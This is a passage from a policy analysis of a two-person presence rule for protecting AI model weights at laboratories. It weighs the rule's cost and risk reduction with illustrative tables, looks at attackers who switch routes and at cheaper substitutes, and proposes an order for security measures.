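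Storage should come next. Encryption makes a stolen drive much less useful, but supervising a visit every week or two takes little staff time. The rule should cover stored checkpoints as well as the finished weights.

Accelerator halls are the hardest case because they hold readable weights and receive thousands of visits. A laboratory could require two people only when a cabinet is open or someone is working in an aisle beside running accelerators. An electrician in another part of the building could then work under ordinary access rules. This narrower rule is easier to enforce if the weight enclave has its own room, because a guard can count people at a door more easily than between racks. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building among its *Open Questions*.

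Applying the rule to the whole site is hard to justify if the only goal is to protect weights. Thiergart and colleagues extend it to offices connected to the protected network, but they also want to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage. Their draft already keeps the weights away from those offices by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and requiring the laboratory to test and sign all code before it runs there. A researcher alone at an office terminal would have to get past those controls to copy the weights, and a colleague at the next desk might not notice. Multi-party authorization would be a better use of the second person's time.

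### An estimate with illustrative numbers

The rule can remove only the part of the theft risk that depends on somebody being alone with the equipment. The calculation is:

Risk removed = share of theft risk through lone physical access × fraction of that risk the rule stops

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the risk comes from authorized people with physical access working alone, and that the rule stops 80 percent of that. The rule would then remove 4 percent of the total risk. Staged thefts can help estimate how much the rule stops, though they won't show how often an insider would recruit the companion. Nobody has good data on the share of risk that comes from people working alone. RAND's count of routes doesn't provide that share, and many physical thefts don't involve an authorized person working alone.

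The rule removes a larger share of the total risk when other controls reduce the other risks. Suppose the total risk is 100 units, with 5 from lone physical access and 95 from everything else. If better network security and other measures cut the 95 units by nine-tenths, the total falls to 14.5. The 4 units that the rule removes are then about 28 percent of the total, up from 4 percent.

| Share through lone physical access | Fraction the rule stops | Reduction in the original risk | Reduction in the remaining risk after other controls |
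|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 28% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 29% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 57% |

The rule removes the same 4 units of risk in both cases, and its share rises from 4 to 28 percent only because the other controls reduce the total. If a laboratory originally faces a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, those 4 units are worth $800,000 a year with or without the other controls. That is slightly less than the estimated cost of companions for the large hall. Covering only the master keys and storage would cost far less.

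Counting only a laboratory's own losses probably undervalues the rule. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised system could cause, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. If the total harm from a theft were $10 billion, the same reduction would be worth $8 million a year. A government deciding whether to require the rule should use the total harm.

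### When attackers change routes

The calculation above assumes that each attacker uses only one route. That is reasonable for a technician who can open a server but not break into a network, though unrealistic for a state intelligence service, which can compare routes and choose the easiest.

Suppose such an attacker would succeed 60 percent of the time over the network and 30 percent of the time by sending in one person. Assume again that the presence rule stops 80 percent of theft attempts by one person on site, and that network controls stop 90 percent of network thefts.

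| Controls in place | Success over the network | Success through a lone visitor | Success by the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Presence rule only | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| Network controls only | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The presence rule alone does not reduce this attacker's chance of stealing the weights, but after the laboratory improves its network controls, the rule cuts that chance from 30 to 6 percent. This is a stronger reason than the 28 percent figure to put network controls first. Network controls alone also reduce risk less than they seem to, because some of the attackers they stop will try the server hall instead.

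If the attacker also has a third route, such as a compromised supplier, with a 20 percent chance of success, the figure in the last row becomes 20 percent, and a stricter presence rule won't lower it. Before paying for more companions, an evaluator should therefore ask which route would be easiest for a capable attacker once the rule is in force.

### Cheaper substitutes for a second person

A laboratory can get some of the rule's benefit without occupying another employee for the whole visit. The most direct measure is to withdraw a machine's keys before each repair, though a device planted during the repair could still cause trouble afterwards.

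Searches at the exit can catch stolen drives, but not a device a visitor leaves behind. Locked cabinets limit each visitor to the machine named in the work order, but they don't control what the visitor does to it. Tamper-evident seals can add evidence of interference, although earlier tests showed that people can easily defeat them.

Cameras mainly help investigators after a theft unless somebody watches the video live. One person could watch several repairs at once and stop a suspicious one, which would be cheaper than sending a companion to each. The technician's back may block a ceiling camera, so the laboratory would also need a camera close to the work. The person watching needs a quick way to lock the exit or call a guard.

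Escorting only vendors and unvetted staff saves more labor, but it lets the laboratory's own technicians, who know the equipment and routine best, work alone. That may be acceptable for stopping an opportunistic contractor, but not a trusted insider.

Suppose a combination of these substitutes stops three-quarters of the theft risk from lone physical access. In the earlier example with other controls already in place, that risk falls from 5 units to 1.25, and the total falls from 14.5 to 10.75. This 26 percent reduction is almost as large as the presence rule would have achieved. Adding the rule afterwards removes one more unit, or 9 percent of what is left. If the substitutes catch stolen drives but miss planted devices, however, a capable attacker will plant a device, and the second person becomes more valuable again.

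The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) suggest that, between measures with equal protection and total cost, a data center should prefer the one that interferes least with operations. A laboratory can compare a companion with the substitutes by staging the same thefts against each. If the results are similar for both stolen drives and planted devices, the substitutes are the better choice.

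Another option is to let people in less often. Microsoft's Project Natick kept servers for two years in a sealed underwater capsule, where nobody could repair them. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). AI servers seem to fail too often for this. At a failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, a hall that nobody entered for a year would lose between 22 and 46 percent of its servers, unless sealing the hall made them much more reliable.

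Saving repairs for one supervised round a week is more realistic, but still costly. On average, about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the servers would be waiting for repair. If an hour of accelerator time is worth $3, that would cost a hall with 100,000 accelerators roughly $6 million to $15 million a year, far more than paying the companions. A daily round would cost about a seventh as much and let the laboratory schedule its most skilled companions for the same few hours.

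### Why the experts disagree

RAND's experts ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against every attacker to thinking nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. Measures that slow down work were among the most controversial, and a ban on working alone would plainly slow work down.

If the optimists are right, a laboratory that has fully implemented SL3 gains little by adding a presence rule. If the pessimists are right, the rule won't stop the most capable states but can still stop a lone technician. The pessimists' view is therefore a reason to doubt any claim that a laboratory has reached SL5, but a much weaker reason to let anyone be alone with the master keys.

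The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A short access list makes collusion less likely but the presence rule harder to staff. Filling two posts around the clock takes about ten people, and the rule that pairs should rotate and approvers should not attend raises that number. Scheduling repair rounds during the day would ease this problem, as would RAND's suggestion of restricted interfaces, which let researchers use a model without direct access to its weights.

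RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom it classed as insider-threat specialists. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which ones reduced risk the most. Their views are a reasonable basis for listing precautions, but a poor one for estimating how much risk any single precaution removes.

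Testing could settle part of the argument for a particular site, and the results would be better evidence than an expert's general opinion. A laboratory that has met SL3 could give skilled testers a technician's badge and let them work alone. If they can obtain the weights, the SL3 measures aren't enough there. To simulate the strongest attackers, Nevo proposes quarterly exercises, led by American military and intelligence agencies, that would use physical intrusion, unknown software flaws and insiders' credentials.

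### What to do first and what to start early

RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one security level's controls in place before spending heavily on the next. For a laboratory that is considering a presence rule in its accelerator halls, the following order makes sense:

1. Delete unnecessary copies of the weights. Each storage system that no longer holds a copy is one fewer place to supervise.
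2. Reduce the number of people with access, both to the rooms and to the weights over the network.
3. Protect accounts with physical security keys and secure the help desk that can replace them. Otherwise an attacker may not need to enter the building.
4. Require several people to approve copies of the weights, changes to sensitive code and any use of the master keys.
5. Limit how much data can leave the protected machines.

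The presence rule should be ready in the accelerator halls when the egress limits take effect, because slowing theft over the network makes the halls a more attractive target. In the master-key rooms, the rule should start without waiting for those limits, since supervising a dozen or so visits a year takes too little effort to delay the other work.

Preparation has to start much earlier. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and argues that laboratories can't add the necessary buildings, hardware and organization at short notice. Moving the accelerators that hold weights into a separate room, installing interlocking doors and vetting enough people for every shift takes far longer than writing a presence rule. The task force also hasn't resolved some legal questions about vetting, such as how to screen employees who aren't US citizens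 and how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, including California and Illinois.

Nevo would begin with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could test the security measures and train staff before anyone builds full-scale SL5 facilities, which Nevo expects to require tens of billions of dollars in spending. A pilot would also show how often repairs happen and how long the two-person rule delays them, which would replace several of the assumptions above with measurements.

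A laboratory can design separate rooms, clear sight lines and individually locked cabinets into a new hall, then decide later which areas need two people. The Security Industry Association recommends involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease. If a laboratory rents its halls, its lease should include the right to send its own second person into the room, because the landlord may later charge heavily for that right or refuse it.
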